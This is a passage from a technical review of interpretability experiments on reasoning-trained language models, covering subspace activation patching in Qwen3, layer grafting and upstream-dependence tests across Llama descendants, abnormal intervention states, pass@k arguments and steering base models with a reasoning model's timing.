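Qᵀ measures the difference between the models along the eight directions, and Q turns those eight numbers back into a full-width vector. In a toy case, the stream has two numbers and there is one direction, (0.6, 0.8). If the host's state is (1, 2) and the donor's is (6, 2), the difference is (5, 0), which has a component of 3 along that direction. The patch adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) to the host's state, giving (2.8, 4.4). The host now matches the donor along that direction and keeps its own component perpendicular to it.

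Zhu and colleagues applied this patch after all 36 layers except the last, at every position, throughout generation. They also tried two control subspaces of the same size, one made of the directions in which the original model's activations varied most and one chosen at random. The table shows their accuracies converted to correct attempts out of 180.

| Host | Patched from the other model | Correct attempts | Accuracy | Share of the gain | Average response (tokens) |
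|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 34 | 18.9% | | 2,700 |
| RL-trained | Nothing | 74 | 41.1% | | 7,000 |
| RL-trained | Think subspace | 44 | 24.4% | 75% removed | 4,200 |
| RL-trained | High-variance subspace | 65 | 36.1% | 22% removed | 6,200 |
| RL-trained | Random subspace | 75 | 41.7% | None removed | 6,900 |
| Original | Think subspace | 54 | 30.0% | 50% transferred | 4,500 |
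| Original | High-variance subspace | 44 | 24.4% | 25% transferred | 3,100 |
| Original | Random subspace | 38 | 21.1% | 10% transferred | 2,800 |

Reinforcement learning had added 40 correct attempts. Putting the original model's eight components back into the trained model removed 30 of them, and putting the trained model's components into the original model added 20. Patching the average difference without the other seven directions removed only 9. Widening the subspace to 16 dimensions increased the number of correct attempts added to the original model from 20 to 24.

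If all 180 attempts are treated as independent, the loss of 30 is roughly 3.4 standard errors and the gain of 20 is roughly 2.5. The differences from the high-variance control are less certain. The think subspace removed 21 more correct attempts than the control did (2.4 standard errors) but transferred only 10 more (1.2). The evidence that these eight directions are necessary for the gain is therefore stronger than the evidence that they transfer it better than other prominent directions. The two subspaces also overlap somewhat, which may explain part of the control's effect.

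Subspace patches can also open a dormant pathway, creating a signal that neither model had. Zhou lists this among the known hazards of patching. Suppose a stream has two numbers, which are (0, 0) in the host and (2, 0) in the donor. No later layer uses the first number, but later layers respond strongly to the second. Patching along the diagonal, where the two numbers are equal, changes the host's stream to (1, 1), so the second number now affects the output although it was the same in both models. The small effects of the random subspace and the gain in the original model make general damage an unlikely explanation for Zhu and colleagues' results, but they don't rule out this artefact.

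The think subspace also affected how much the models wrote, so its effect on accuracy might come just from more checking. A separate experiment suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Zhu and colleagues added a multiple of a thinking direction to the original model's activations at layer 18, with one attempt per problem. At half strength, the model used about as many words of reflection as the RL-trained model but solved only 29% of the problems, while the RL-trained model solved 43%. At full strength, it solved 60%, although 24% of the responses reached the token limit.

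### The heads that read the empty block

The two prompts differ only in the empty thinking block, which can affect the response only through attention. Zhu and colleagues therefore looked for the heads that attend to the block. About 90% of heads gave it less than 1% of their attention, while seven heads in the 8B model gave it at least 10%.

They then blocked attention to those four tokens in the original model. Blocking it in all heads moved the activations slightly past the thinking mode (α = 1.11). Blocking it in only the 5% of heads that attended to the tokens most gave α = 0.78, and blocking it in a random 5% gave 0.03. A small group of heads is therefore mostly responsible for keeping the model out of its thinking mode.

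Reinforcement learning appears to act through the same group. Zhu and colleagues ran the original 8B model over fixed responses and patched in the RL-trained model's output for one head at a time. Head 19 in layer 18 (L18H19) alone produced 44% of the activation shift, and it produced the same share on 60 responses that they hadn't used to rank the heads. This head gives the empty block 25% of its attention. It also had the largest effect in the 4B model (37%), while a head in layer 19 had the largest effect in the 1.7B model (54%).

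The separate effects of all the heads tested in the 8B model add up to 250%, so they overlap heavily and can't be read as shares of the shift. Some heads also pushed in the opposite direction. The percentages measure changes in activations on prewritten text, not problems solved, so L18H19 could carry 44% of the shift without a patch to it alone recovering a similar share of the accuracy gain. Its position in the middle of the network is evidence about where the model detects which mode it is in, which may be far from where it works out solutions.

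### Scaling the weight update

Zhu and colleagues also tested where the training was heading by exaggerating it. If W₀ is the original weights and ΔW is the change from reinforcement learning, they ran models with weights

W₀ + cΔW

for values of c above 1, with no further training. The table gives results for the 8B model with thinking off.

| c | Accuracy | Responses finished within the limit | Responses with a closing thinking marker | α |
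|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.8% | 100% | 0% | 0.55 |
| 1.5 | 57.2% | 97% | 6% | 0.79 |
| 2 | 69.4% | 90% | 19% | 0.98 |
| 3 | 72.2% | 82% | 51% | 1.25 |
| 4 | 61.1% | 59% | 54% | 1.42 |
| 5 | 41.7% | 34% | 41% | 1.55 |

The most striking result is that the scaled models wrote the closing marker once per response, without having opened a thinking block. It typically appeared 91% of the way through, compared with 92% in the real thinking mode. The prompt had already closed the thinking block, training did not reward the marker, and the original model never produced it in 1,260 responses with thinking off. The marker's appearance is hard to explain if training taught only new mathematical methods.

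Accuracy approached the thinking mode's 74% but didn't pass it. This fits the leakage account, but Zhu and colleagues chose the values of c on the same 90 problems, and the unfinished responses at c = 3 probably lowered the model's accuracy. When they multiplied an update from much earlier in training by 7, it reached almost the same accuracy (68%), and its α was also close to 1.

All of these experiments start from a model that had already learned to reason at length but was given a prompt that suppressed that reasoning. A pretrained base model has no such mode, so reinforcement learning or distillation might change it differently. The method would also need adapting, because a base model has no pair of prompts from which to build a think subspace. An experimenter could build one from the differences between the base and reasoning-trained models on separate problems. This would be a less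 independent test, because directions chosen because the two models differ along them are more likely to carry some of the gain.

### Relaying a change and originating it

A patch can make part of a model look important even if training never changed that part. Suppose layer 5 sends a signal to keep checking, with strength 0 in the base model and 1 after training. A head in layer 18 has the same weights in both models and multiplies the signal by 3, so it outputs 0 in the base model and 3 in the trained one.

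| Change to the base model | Signal from layer 5 | Output of the head |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Patch in the head's output | 0 | 3 |
| Graft in the head's weights | 0 | 0 |
| Graft in layer 5's weights | 1 | 3 |

The patch attributes the whole effect to the head, but the grafts show that the change starts in layer 5 and the head only passes it on. A failed graft can also mislead. If training had also raised the head's multiplier from 3 to 4, grafting the head's weights alone would still give 0, because the base model's layer 5 provides nothing for the head to multiply. Detecting such a dependence requires testing every combination of early and late layers from the two models.

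Sun and colleagues found signs of relaying when they compared patching with grafting on an instruction to write only in capital letters. Disabling a few of the attention heads that patching had ranked highest badly damaged performance, but supplying those heads to the base model recovered little of it. Supplying the MLP units that grafting had ranked highest recovered much more. Sun and colleagues also traced the inputs of the 20 top-ranked heads back to the units that supplied them. On average, grafting had independently identified about 35% of those units. The evidence comes from formatting instructions, so the same difference between heads and MLP units may not hold in mathematics.

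Laubrock's authorship experiment shows a similar contrast. Patching had located the effect of further training in the middle and later layers, but hybrid models made from two checkpoints traced it to weights in the early layers.

Zhu and colleagues measured relaying directly. If a module's input is x in the original model and x′ in the RL-trained one, its output changes by

(W₀x′ − W₀x) + ΔWx′

The part in brackets comes from the original weights acting on a changed input, and the rest comes from the weight update. For the modules that write to the residual stream, the bracketed part accounted for more than 99% of the shift towards the thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues caution that almost any small update to a large network would give a similar result, so the 99% figure isn't evidence of leakage.

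A second test removed the part of the weight update that writes directly into the think subspace and left everything else in place. Accuracy was 43.5%, compared with 43.1% for the full update, so removing these weight changes eliminated none of the gain, even though exchanging the activations in the same subspace had eliminated 75% of it. The subspace carries much of the gain while the model runs, but its signal comes almost entirely from original weights responding to changes made elsewhere.

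They also applied the update to only some kinds of module, which amounts to a module graft at every depth. Updating only the modules that write to the residual stream (the attention output projections and the MLPs' compressing projections) gave 25.0% accuracy, while updating only the other attention and MLP projections gave 34.3%. The original model scored 18.9%, so these updates recovered 25% and 64% of the full update's gain. This counts against extending Shao and Wu's proposal about output projections to this pair, although their donor was a distilled model and this one was trained with reinforcement learning.

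### Thinking on and off within one model

Another Qwen3 study, *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026), patched activations between the thinking and non-thinking modes of a single model and found no decisive layer depth. It tested whether models followed checkable instructions, such as using no commas or writing a certain number of words. Thinking tended to help with instructions that required planning and to hurt with those that required an exact form. Switching modes changed a pass to a fail or the reverse in 10 to 20% of prompts.

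For a sample of these cases, Senthil Kumar recorded the output of every attention and MLP module while the model processed the prompt in the mode that passed. Each test patched one of these outputs into the failing mode, then let the model write a complete new answer. Averaged over layers, the patches fixed 32 to 58% of the failures on exact form, depending on model size, and 14 to 40% of the failures on planning. Within each model, the gap between the two kinds of instruction varied by at most 8 percentage points across five depth ranges. Attention and MLP patches were about equally effective.

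Senthil Kumar concludes that the relevant information is spread through the network. But on the failures that at least one patch fixed, more than three quarters of all patches tried worked. These answers may have been so close to passing that almost any change would correct them. Patching in random noise would test this.

The prompt alignment raises a further doubt. Senthil Kumar matched the two prompts token by token up to the end of the shorter one. In the Qwen3 format that Zhu and colleagues describe, the prompts are identical until the empty block at the end. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they should be the same in both modes throughout the shared part. Unless Senthil Kumar's prompts differed in some other way, the patches changed little or nothing, and small numerical differences between runs could account for many of the corrected answers.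 The patches also stopped at the end of the prompt, whereas Zhu and colleagues' continued through every generated token. The even results across depth are therefore weak evidence against a mode signal that enters through a few heads in the middle layers.

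## Testing whether transplanted late layers depend on the early ones

Late layers that respond to a signal from the retrained early layers can be essential in their own model but fail to improve the base model when transplanted into it. Detecting this requires running every combination of early and late layers, as Zhou did in May 2026 with several models trained from the same base.

### Four combinations of early and late layers

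The test divides both models at the same boundary. U is the residual stream just below the boundary, and L is the set of layers above it. The subscript B marks the base model and D marks its descendant, any model trained further from that base. Of the four combinations of U and L, two are the original models and two are hybrids. Zhou made the hybrids by patching the entire residual stream, which is equivalent to grafting whole layers.

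To decide what to measure, Zhou let both models continue the same prompt, always with the likeliest token, until their choices differed. Suppose the base model picks "so" and the descendant picks "wait". Each combination then gets a margin:

Y(U, L) = score of the descendant's token − score of the base model's token

The scores are logits, the output head's values before softmax. Each extra logit multiplies the odds of "wait" over "so" by 2.7. Zhou then measured the effect of switching to the descendant's late layers, once after the base model's early layers and once after the descendant's own:

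Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B)

Δ_D = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B)

C = Δ_D − Δ_B

The sign of C, the upstream dependence, distinguishes the two circuits described earlier, in which training changed part A in layer 12 and part B in layer 20. In this example, the boundary is at layer 16 and we count solved problems instead of logits. If both parts must be present, the trained late layers add 40 solved problems after their own early layers and none after the base model's, so C is +40. If either part is enough, they add none after their own early layers and 40 after the base model's, so C is −40. If the two contributions add up, C is zero.

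In full, C is Y(U_D, L_D) + Y(U_B, L_B) − Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B). This expression stays the same if the early and late layers trade roles. A positive C therefore means that the two halves work better on average when they come from the same model, but it doesn't show which half depends on the other.

### Seven models from one base

OpenMath2 is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that was trained on written solutions to mathematics problems. Zhou placed the boundary at layer 19, which left 13 late layers. On mathematics prompts, OpenMath2's late layers raised the margin by 3.430 logits after the base model's early layers and by 3.275 after their own. C was about −0.15, and its interval included zero. The late layers multiplied the odds of the descendant's token by about 30, and their effect was about as large without the retrained early layers as with them.

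Zhou then tested seven descendants of the same base on 1,400 mixed prompts.

| Descendant | Further training | C (logits) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | Supervised, mathematics | −0.54 | −0.67 to −0.41 |
| Tulu SFT | Supervised, general | +0.46 | +0.42 to +0.50 |
| R1-Distill-Llama | Distillation | +1.39 | +1.27 to +1.51 |
| Meta Instruct | Instruction tuning | +1.57 | +1.45 to +1.69 |
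| Hermes-3 | Instruction tuning | +1.65 | +1.56 to +1.74 |
| Tulu DPO | Tulu SFT plus preference optimisation | +1.73 | +1.64 to +1.83 |
| Tulu Final | Tulu DPO plus RLVR | +2.20 | +2.09 to +2.32 |

R1-Distill-Llama and OpenMath2 both came from supervised training on written solutions, but C has opposite signs for the two. R1-Distill-Llama's late layers had a larger effect when they followed their own early layers, while OpenMath2's had a slightly larger effect when they followed the base model's. Further training doesn't always create dependence. When Zhou trained the base model on code or biomedical text, C stayed within 0.02 of zero on these prompts.

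The result for R1-Distill-Llama is less informative about mathematics than it looks, because only 200 of the 1,400 prompts were reasoning questions. The rest covered facts, formatting, conversation, safety and style, and Zhou gives no separate figure for this model on mathematics. The model's late layers may depend on the early ones mainly when it starts a reply in its own style, and much less in the middle of a calculation.

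### The same answers with different dependence

The seven models differ in their data, methods and amount of training, so the table can't show what makes late layers depend on early ones. Zhou therefore trained pairs of models to give the same answers to the same problems in one of four formats: plain text, JSON, XML or reversed. One model in each pair received an ordinary instruction naming the format, while the other received a made-up code such as DAX and had to learn its meaning. After training, both used the requested format at least 99.8% of the time.

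| Base model | Run | C, ordinary instruction | C, made-up code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | +0.8 | +3.9 | +3.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2 | +0.4 | +9.9 | +9.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | +1.6 | +5.7 | +4.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | −4.5 | −2.5 | +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | −6.2 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | −3.8 | +2.9 | +6.7 |

The made-up code increased C in all six pairs. Zhou's explanation is that the base model already represents an ordinary request for JSON, so new late layers can use that representation, but the early layers have to learn to interpret a made-up code. The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. When Zhou scored only the correct token instead of its margin over an alternative, the average shift for Qwen fell from 5.6 to 2.2 logits, with an interval from 0.1 to 5.0.

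A similar division might separate two kinds of reasoning training. Transplanted late layers should still work if they only raise the score of "wait" in situations the base model already recognises, but they should fail if they respond to a newly learned signal. This is speculative, because the experiment tested output formats, not reasoning.

### Checks and limits

Zhou ran most of the checks on five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, with 4 to 32 billion weights. The self-patching check described earlier ruled out simple coding errors. To test for mismatched coordinates, Zhou fitted a rotation between the two models' states on half the prompts and applied it to the other half. Average C barely changed, from 1.609 to 1.615. It was positive in every pair at every boundary tested. The average was 1.7 with the boundary 40% of the way up the layers, peaked at 1.8 at halfway, and fell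 to 0.3 when only the final layer came from the other model. The change was gradual, with no sign of a single depth where the dependence begins.

General damage in the hybrids could still produce a positive C. Suppose the base model scores its own token 1 logit above the descendant's, the descendant scores its own token 3 logits above the base model's, and both hybrids are so disrupted that they score the two tokens equally. Then Δ_B is 0 − (−1) = 1, Δ_D is 3 − 0 = 3, and C is 2, even though the late layers aren't using any particular early signal.

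The five pairs show some signs of this dependence. After the base model's early layers, switching to the trained late layers changed the top token in 48.6% of cases, but to the instruction-tuned model's token in only 22.3% of cases. More than half of the changes were therefore to some other token. When the trained late layers followed their own early layers, the figures were 52.9% and 51.3%. Zhou's control with scrambled coordinates produced about 0.31 times the normal effect, so general disruption may explain part of the dependence, but probably not most of it.

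The main measurement covers one token per prompt, chosen because the models disagreed there. At randomly chosen later disagreements, C was 56% as large. On GSM8K, Zhou also made two descendants use either their own token or the base model's at a point where they disagreed. Accuracy was 3.2 and 2.5 percentage points higher with their own token, but the unmodified descendant wrote the rest of each solution, so a hybrid that had to write the whole solution could still fail.

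### Measuring dependence in solved problems

The test also works with accuracy. C is then the gain from moving both halves, minus the gain from the early half alone and the gain from the late half alone. Li and colleagues' vision-language hybrids already include every combination needed. Their text-reasoning scores give these values of C, in percentage points:

| Boundary | OpenMMReasoner | MMR1 | ReVisual-R1 |
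|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 9 | +2 | −18 | −1 |
| After layer 18 | +5 | −6 | +1 |

C combines four noisy scores, so its standard error is about twice that of a single score, or roughly 8 points here. Only the −18 is large relative to that error, and it comes from the unexplained 19-point jump in the MMR1 recipe. C is close to zero at both boundaries in ReVisual-R1, the only recipe with a clear gain to explain. This is no evidence that ReVisual-R1's late layers need the retrained early ones, but the test is too small to rule out a moderate dependence.

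The medical exchange by Lee and colleagues gives a clearer result. The medical model's layers 13 to 18 raised accuracy by 6.4 points inside the instruction-tuned model but lowered it by 0.9 points inside the medical model, compared with the instruction-tuned model's layers 13 to 18. C is therefore −7.3 points, about four standard errors from zero if the two comparisons were independent. This resembles the circuit in which either part is enough.

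In Laubrock's authorship task, the late layers hardly matter. Further training changed OLMo 2's sensitivity score from −0.12 to −0.50. Patching the trained model's layer-14 states into the base model, at the positions after the text, gave −0.59. Patching the base model's states into the trained model gave −0.02. The trained late layers therefore raised the score by 0.10 after base states and by 0.09 after trained ones, so C is almost zero.

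### Interpreting a failed graft

Separating layers that were trained together can reduce accuracy even when the layers are useful. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) trained an eight-layer image classifier, froze its lowest layers, reset the others to random values and retrained those on the same task. Accuracy recovered fully when they froze one or two layers, but not when they froze three to six, and the loss was largest at four and five. The frozen layers already suited the task, so a poor fit to the task can't explain the loss. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that neighbouring layers had adapted to each other in a way that the upper layers couldn't relearn alone. A graft involves no retraining, so the problem could be worse.

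The late layers in the OLMo grafts may depend on the early ones in this way. With the fully trained donor, layers 24 to 30 fixed only 3 to 5 of the 87 problems in each run and broke 23 to 31. An irrelevant block would have left the host's score roughly unchanged, so these layers were clearly affecting the output. Putting base layers 24 to 30 into the reasoning-trained model would help explain why the graft failed. If that hybrid lost most of the gain from training, the late layers would matter in their own model, and the graft probably failed because the base model lacked the trained early layers they work with. If the hybrid kept the gain, training would have made the late layers incompatible with the base model without making them important for accuracy.

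A graft can also fail because its effect is too small to change an answer. Suppose the base model favours a wrong token by 3 logits, and retrained early and late layers each add 2 logits to the right one. Moving either half leaves the right token 1 logit behind, while moving both puts it 1 logit ahead. C is zero when computed from logits because the contributions add, but if we count only solved problems, neither half appears to work without the other. Measuring both the logit margin and accuracy would distinguish this case from real dependence.

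Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, found that grafts between language models need similar activations at the boundary to work, but that similarity alone isn't enough. Han also restored a corrupted model's activations until their CKA similarity to the original's was about 0.99. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was still at least 100 times worse.

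If transplanting late layers doesn't improve accuracy, that shows only that those layers don't produce the gain in that host model. One way to look for earlier layers that they depend on is to extend the transplant downwards, for example from layers 24–30 to 20–30 and then 16–30. If accuracy rises sharply at one step, the late layers may depend on the layers added at that step. A control should transplant the late layers plus the same number of layers from elsewhere.

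### Internal states that neither model produces

A graft may also fail because it creates activations that neither original model would produce. A full patch inserts a state that is normal for the donor, but the host's next layer was not trained on it and may produce an output that is abnormal for both models. Patching only a few directions can create an abnormal state at the patched layer itself, because the resulting vector combines components of the donor's and host's states.

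*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model's normal states all lie within a circle of radius 1. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are normal, but combining the first number of one with the second number of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre.

An abnormal state is harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part. It can also produce the expected answer through a dormant pathway like the one described earlier. In another example from Grant and colleagues, three units read a state (a, b, c, d), and the model answers A if their total is above zero:

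- Unit 1 = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- Unit 2 = ReLU(b − 0.5)
- Unit 3 = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

The patch adds the average difference between A states and B states, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to two B states.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Normal A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Normal B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
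| Normal B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to A, but the first works only through unit 3, which is inactive in every normal state. A researcher who looked only at the answer would wrongly conclude that the first patch had used the model's normal mechanism.

The same patch can also cause an error later. Grant and colleagues added a third answer, C, to the circuit, which a separate context signal can trigger. With the abnormal activity in unit 3, the model switches to C once the signal passes 0.75, but in normal states it never switches below 1. A hybrid might likewise choose the right token at one position and make an error a thousand tokens later.

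Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention in language models moved activations outside their normal distribution. Those interventions stayed within one model. Mixing two models seems at least as likely to cause the problem, but researchers would have to measure the size of the effect for each pair.

### Detecting abnormal states

The most direct check is to measure how far a hybrid's activations are from normal ones. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, uses the Mahalanobis distance:

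distance = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here μ is the average normal activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much normal activations vary in each direction. If one number has a standard deviation of 1 and another, independent of it, has a standard deviation of 10, a shift of 5 gives a distance of 5 in the first and 0.5 in the second. In a stream 4,096 numbers wide, Σ has no inverse unless it is estimated from more than 4,096 token positions, so a smaller sample requires some simplification.

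Nadaf's software treats a distant activation as harmless if it has little effect on the output and as suspect if it has a large effect. That rule would flag many successful grafts, because grafts are meant to change the output. It makes more sense to run the hybrid and both parents on the same text and measure how far the hybrid's activations are from each parent's. A successful transfer should produce activations close to the donor's, while activations far from both parents' are a warning sign.

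Grant and colleagues suggest moving the patched state to the nearest region of normal states and running the model again. In the example above, this removed the activity in unit 3, and the model no longer answered A. If a patch still helps after this correction, its benefit probably doesn't depend on the abnormal part of the state.

Another way to look for artefacts is to apply a fraction t of the patch and increase t from 0 to 1. For the first B state in the table, the total stays at zero until t passes two thirds, when unit 3 switches on. For the second, it rises steadily as 0.25t, through a unit that normal A states also use. A sudden rise doesn't prove there is an artefact, since normal mechanisms can have thresholds too, but it shows where to look for units that have left their normal range.

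Repetitive output is the easiest sign to detect. In their medical experiments, Lee and colleagues stopped a response if its last 256 tokens contained three consecutive copies of a sequence 5 to 50 tokens long. In the OLMo experiment, they counted responses that met their repetition rule as wrong, so a low score can mean that the hybrid reasoned badly or that it repeated itself. Reporting the share of repetitive responses separately would show which. That share should also be reported for the unmodified models, because some reasoning-trained models repeat themselves without any graft.

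## Whether a transplant adds ability or switches on what the base model had

A graft that raises accuracy without creating abnormal activations may have added a new ability or switched on one the base model already had. Suppose a model has to check its arithmetic to solve a problem. In one pair of models, training wrote the checking procedure into layer 20. In another pair, the base model could already check its arithmetic, and training only made layer 20 start the check more often. Grafting layer 20 could raise the base model's score equally in both pairs, but in the second pair the grafted layer would only switch on a procedure the base model already had.

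### What each reading predicts

| Test | The graft switches on an existing ability | The graft adds an ability |
|---|---|---|
| Patching a few directions or tokens | Recovers much of the gain | Recovers little, unless the patch carries the missing steps |
| Many attempts at each problem | The ungrafted host catches up | The ungrafted host stays behind |
| Problems the donor fails | The hybrid may solve some with what the host knows | The hybrid gains little |

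None of these tests is decisive alone. Some of Lee and colleagues' grafts solved problems that their donors usually failed. This fits the switching account, but two models' partial abilities could also combine to solve a problem that neither can solve alone. Lee and colleagues also made only 12 attempts at each AIME problem in their main tests, and a model that fails all 12 could still have a 22% chance of success on each attempt.

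### The pass@k argument

The usual measure for many attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a base model solves a problem 1% of the time and its reasoning-trained version solves it 30% of the time, their chances of solving it at least once in 16 attempts are 15% and 99.7%. With 256 attempts, the base model's chance rises to 92%, so most of the difference disappears.

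Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this test to mathematics, programming and visual problems. Models trained with RLVR did better on single attempts, but their base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32B base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model find solutions more reliably without extending the range of problems it can solve.

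Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the AIME 2024 problems that the base model rarely solved. Excluding one ambiguous case, five of the six problems had at least one valid solution.

By contrast, the distilled model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B stayed well above its parent, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, along the whole curve. Yue and colleagues take this as evidence that the distilled model learned new ways of reasoning from its teacher.

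A low pass@k can also understate what reinforcement learning contributed, because training makes a model's attempts more alike. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested this with Qwen3-4B-Base and an RLVR-trained version. The base model wrote the solutions, but where the two models' top tokens differed, at about 4% of positions, the trained model's top token replaced the base model's choice. On 120 AIME problems, this mixture recovered 90.5% of the gain from training on single attempts. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. The lead over the trained model is unlikely to be chance, but the interval for the lead over the base model just includes zero.

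The number of attempts allowed, k, can also decide whether an ability counts as new. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a model that gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). Raising the success rate on each step to 70% increases this to 17% (0.7⁵). At 30% per step, the model would probably fail all of 128 attempts, but it would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024. In their experiments, models trained only on single steps of made-up algebra improved on problems of two to five steps. The researchers call this a new capability, although the training only made known steps more reliable.

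### Steering a base model with a reasoning model's timing

A more direct test is to give the base model only a trigger and see how much accuracy it gains. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, a study first posted in October 2025, did this in three stages:

1. They averaged the reasoning-trained model's activations over each sentence of its solutions. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each activation as a combination of a few directions from a fixed list, sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step.
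2. For each kind, they trained a steering vector, which they add to the base model's activations about 37% of the way up the network. Training adjusted the vectors to make the base model predict the reasoning-trained model's token at positions where the two disagreed. A small extra network learned how strongly to apply them.
3. During generation, both models read the same text. When they agree on the next token, the base model writes it. When they disagree, the autoencoder identifies the kind of step from the reasoning-trained model's activations, and the matching vector steers the base model.

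They call the result a hybrid, but all its layers come from the base model. The table shows percent accuracy on MATH-500 and the recovered share averaged over MATH-500, GSM8K and 1,000 other competition problems. The RLVR-trained models come from the Open-Reasoner-Zero project.

| Base model | Further training | Base | Steered | Reasoning-trained | Average recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
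| Qwen2.5-0.5B | RLVR | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | RLVR | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | RLVR | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distillation | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | −2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | −3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distillation | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 20% |
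| Qwen2.5-32B | Supervised, then RLVR (QwQ-32B) | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 20% |

The RLVR pairs average 76%. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11% for distillation, but that figure matches their results only if it includes QwQ-32B. The four distilled pairs alone average 8%.

The cleanest comparison is at 32B, where both pairs share a base model and the two reasoning-trained models score about equally well. Steering added 20.7 points when guided by the RLVR-trained model and 5.4 points when guided by the distilled model. It also acted on fewer tokens in the RLVR pair, about 12% compared with 23% in the distilled pair.

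The timing and the choice of vector both mattered. In the two RLVR pairs that Venhoff and colleagues used for controls, the full method recovered about 77% of the gain on MATH-500 and GSM8K. Choosing the kind of step at random reduced this to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random directions made the base model worse. Steering at random positions recovered 28% of the gain for the 32B model and none for the 1.5B model.

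Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RLVR mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while distillation changes the steps themselves. They acknowledge that the low distillation figures could instead mean their method found poor vectors. Their limit of 2,048 tokens per response could also explain the figures, because it may have cut off a steered model that had begun to write solutions as long as a distilled model's. The distilled models' own high scores are hard to explain under that limit. The 8B Llama model got 94.0% on MATH-500, whereas Lee and colleagues measured 86.0% on most of the same problems with a limit of 16,384 tokens.

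In the RLVR result, the reasoning-trained model ran alongside the base model throughout and determined when each kind of step was needed, so the result doesn't mean that the base model could do all this alone. If the hard part of a problem is telling when to check or start again, a graft that supplied the ability to do so would add something important.

### Why RLVR and distilled donors shouldn't be pooled

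If Venhoff and colleagues are right, a transplant from an RLVR-trained donor may identify the layers that control when the model starts a procedure, while one from a distilled donor may identify the layers where training changed the procedure itself. These layers could be at different depths, so averaging over both kinds of donor could give an intermediate depth that is wrong for both.

Comparisons of the models' predictions also support treating distilled and RLVR-trained models separately. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared supervised training and RLVR on the same 32B base model. RLVR left the next-token probabilities almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions, while supervised training changed them at many more positions than RLVR did. The 39.2% disagreement in Hu and colleagues' distilled 7B pair is roughly ten times the rate in the 4B RLVR pair above,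 although the models and texts differed.

Lee and colleagues average results across three distilled donors and three Ministral donors that had both supervised training and reinforcement learning. The QwQ-32B result suggests that reinforcement learning after supervised training doesn't make a model resemble one trained with RLVR alone. Separate results for the two groups of donors would show whether the best graft positions also differ between them.

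### Moving output adjustments from a small model to a large one

Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RAST*, transferred the effect of RLVR without moving any weights or internal activations. They ran a large base model alongside a small base model and the small model's RLVR-trained version. At each position, they adjusted the large model's token scores:

new scores = large base + λ(small RLVR-trained − small base)

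They set λ to 1. Suppose the large model scores "so" at 5 and "wait" at 4, and RLVR raised the small model's score for "wait" by 2 without changing "so". The adjusted scores are 5 for "so" and 6 for "wait", which makes "wait" the more likely token.

The table shows accuracy in percent with Qwen2.5-32B as the large model.

| Source of the adjustment | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Small RLVR-trained model alone: MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
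|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 3.3 | | |
| 7B pair | 79.0 | 16.4 | 76.3 | 15.6 |
| 14B pair | 80.7 | 18.3 | 78.2 | 14.4 |
| RLVR on the 32B model itself | 81.3 | 27.6 | | |

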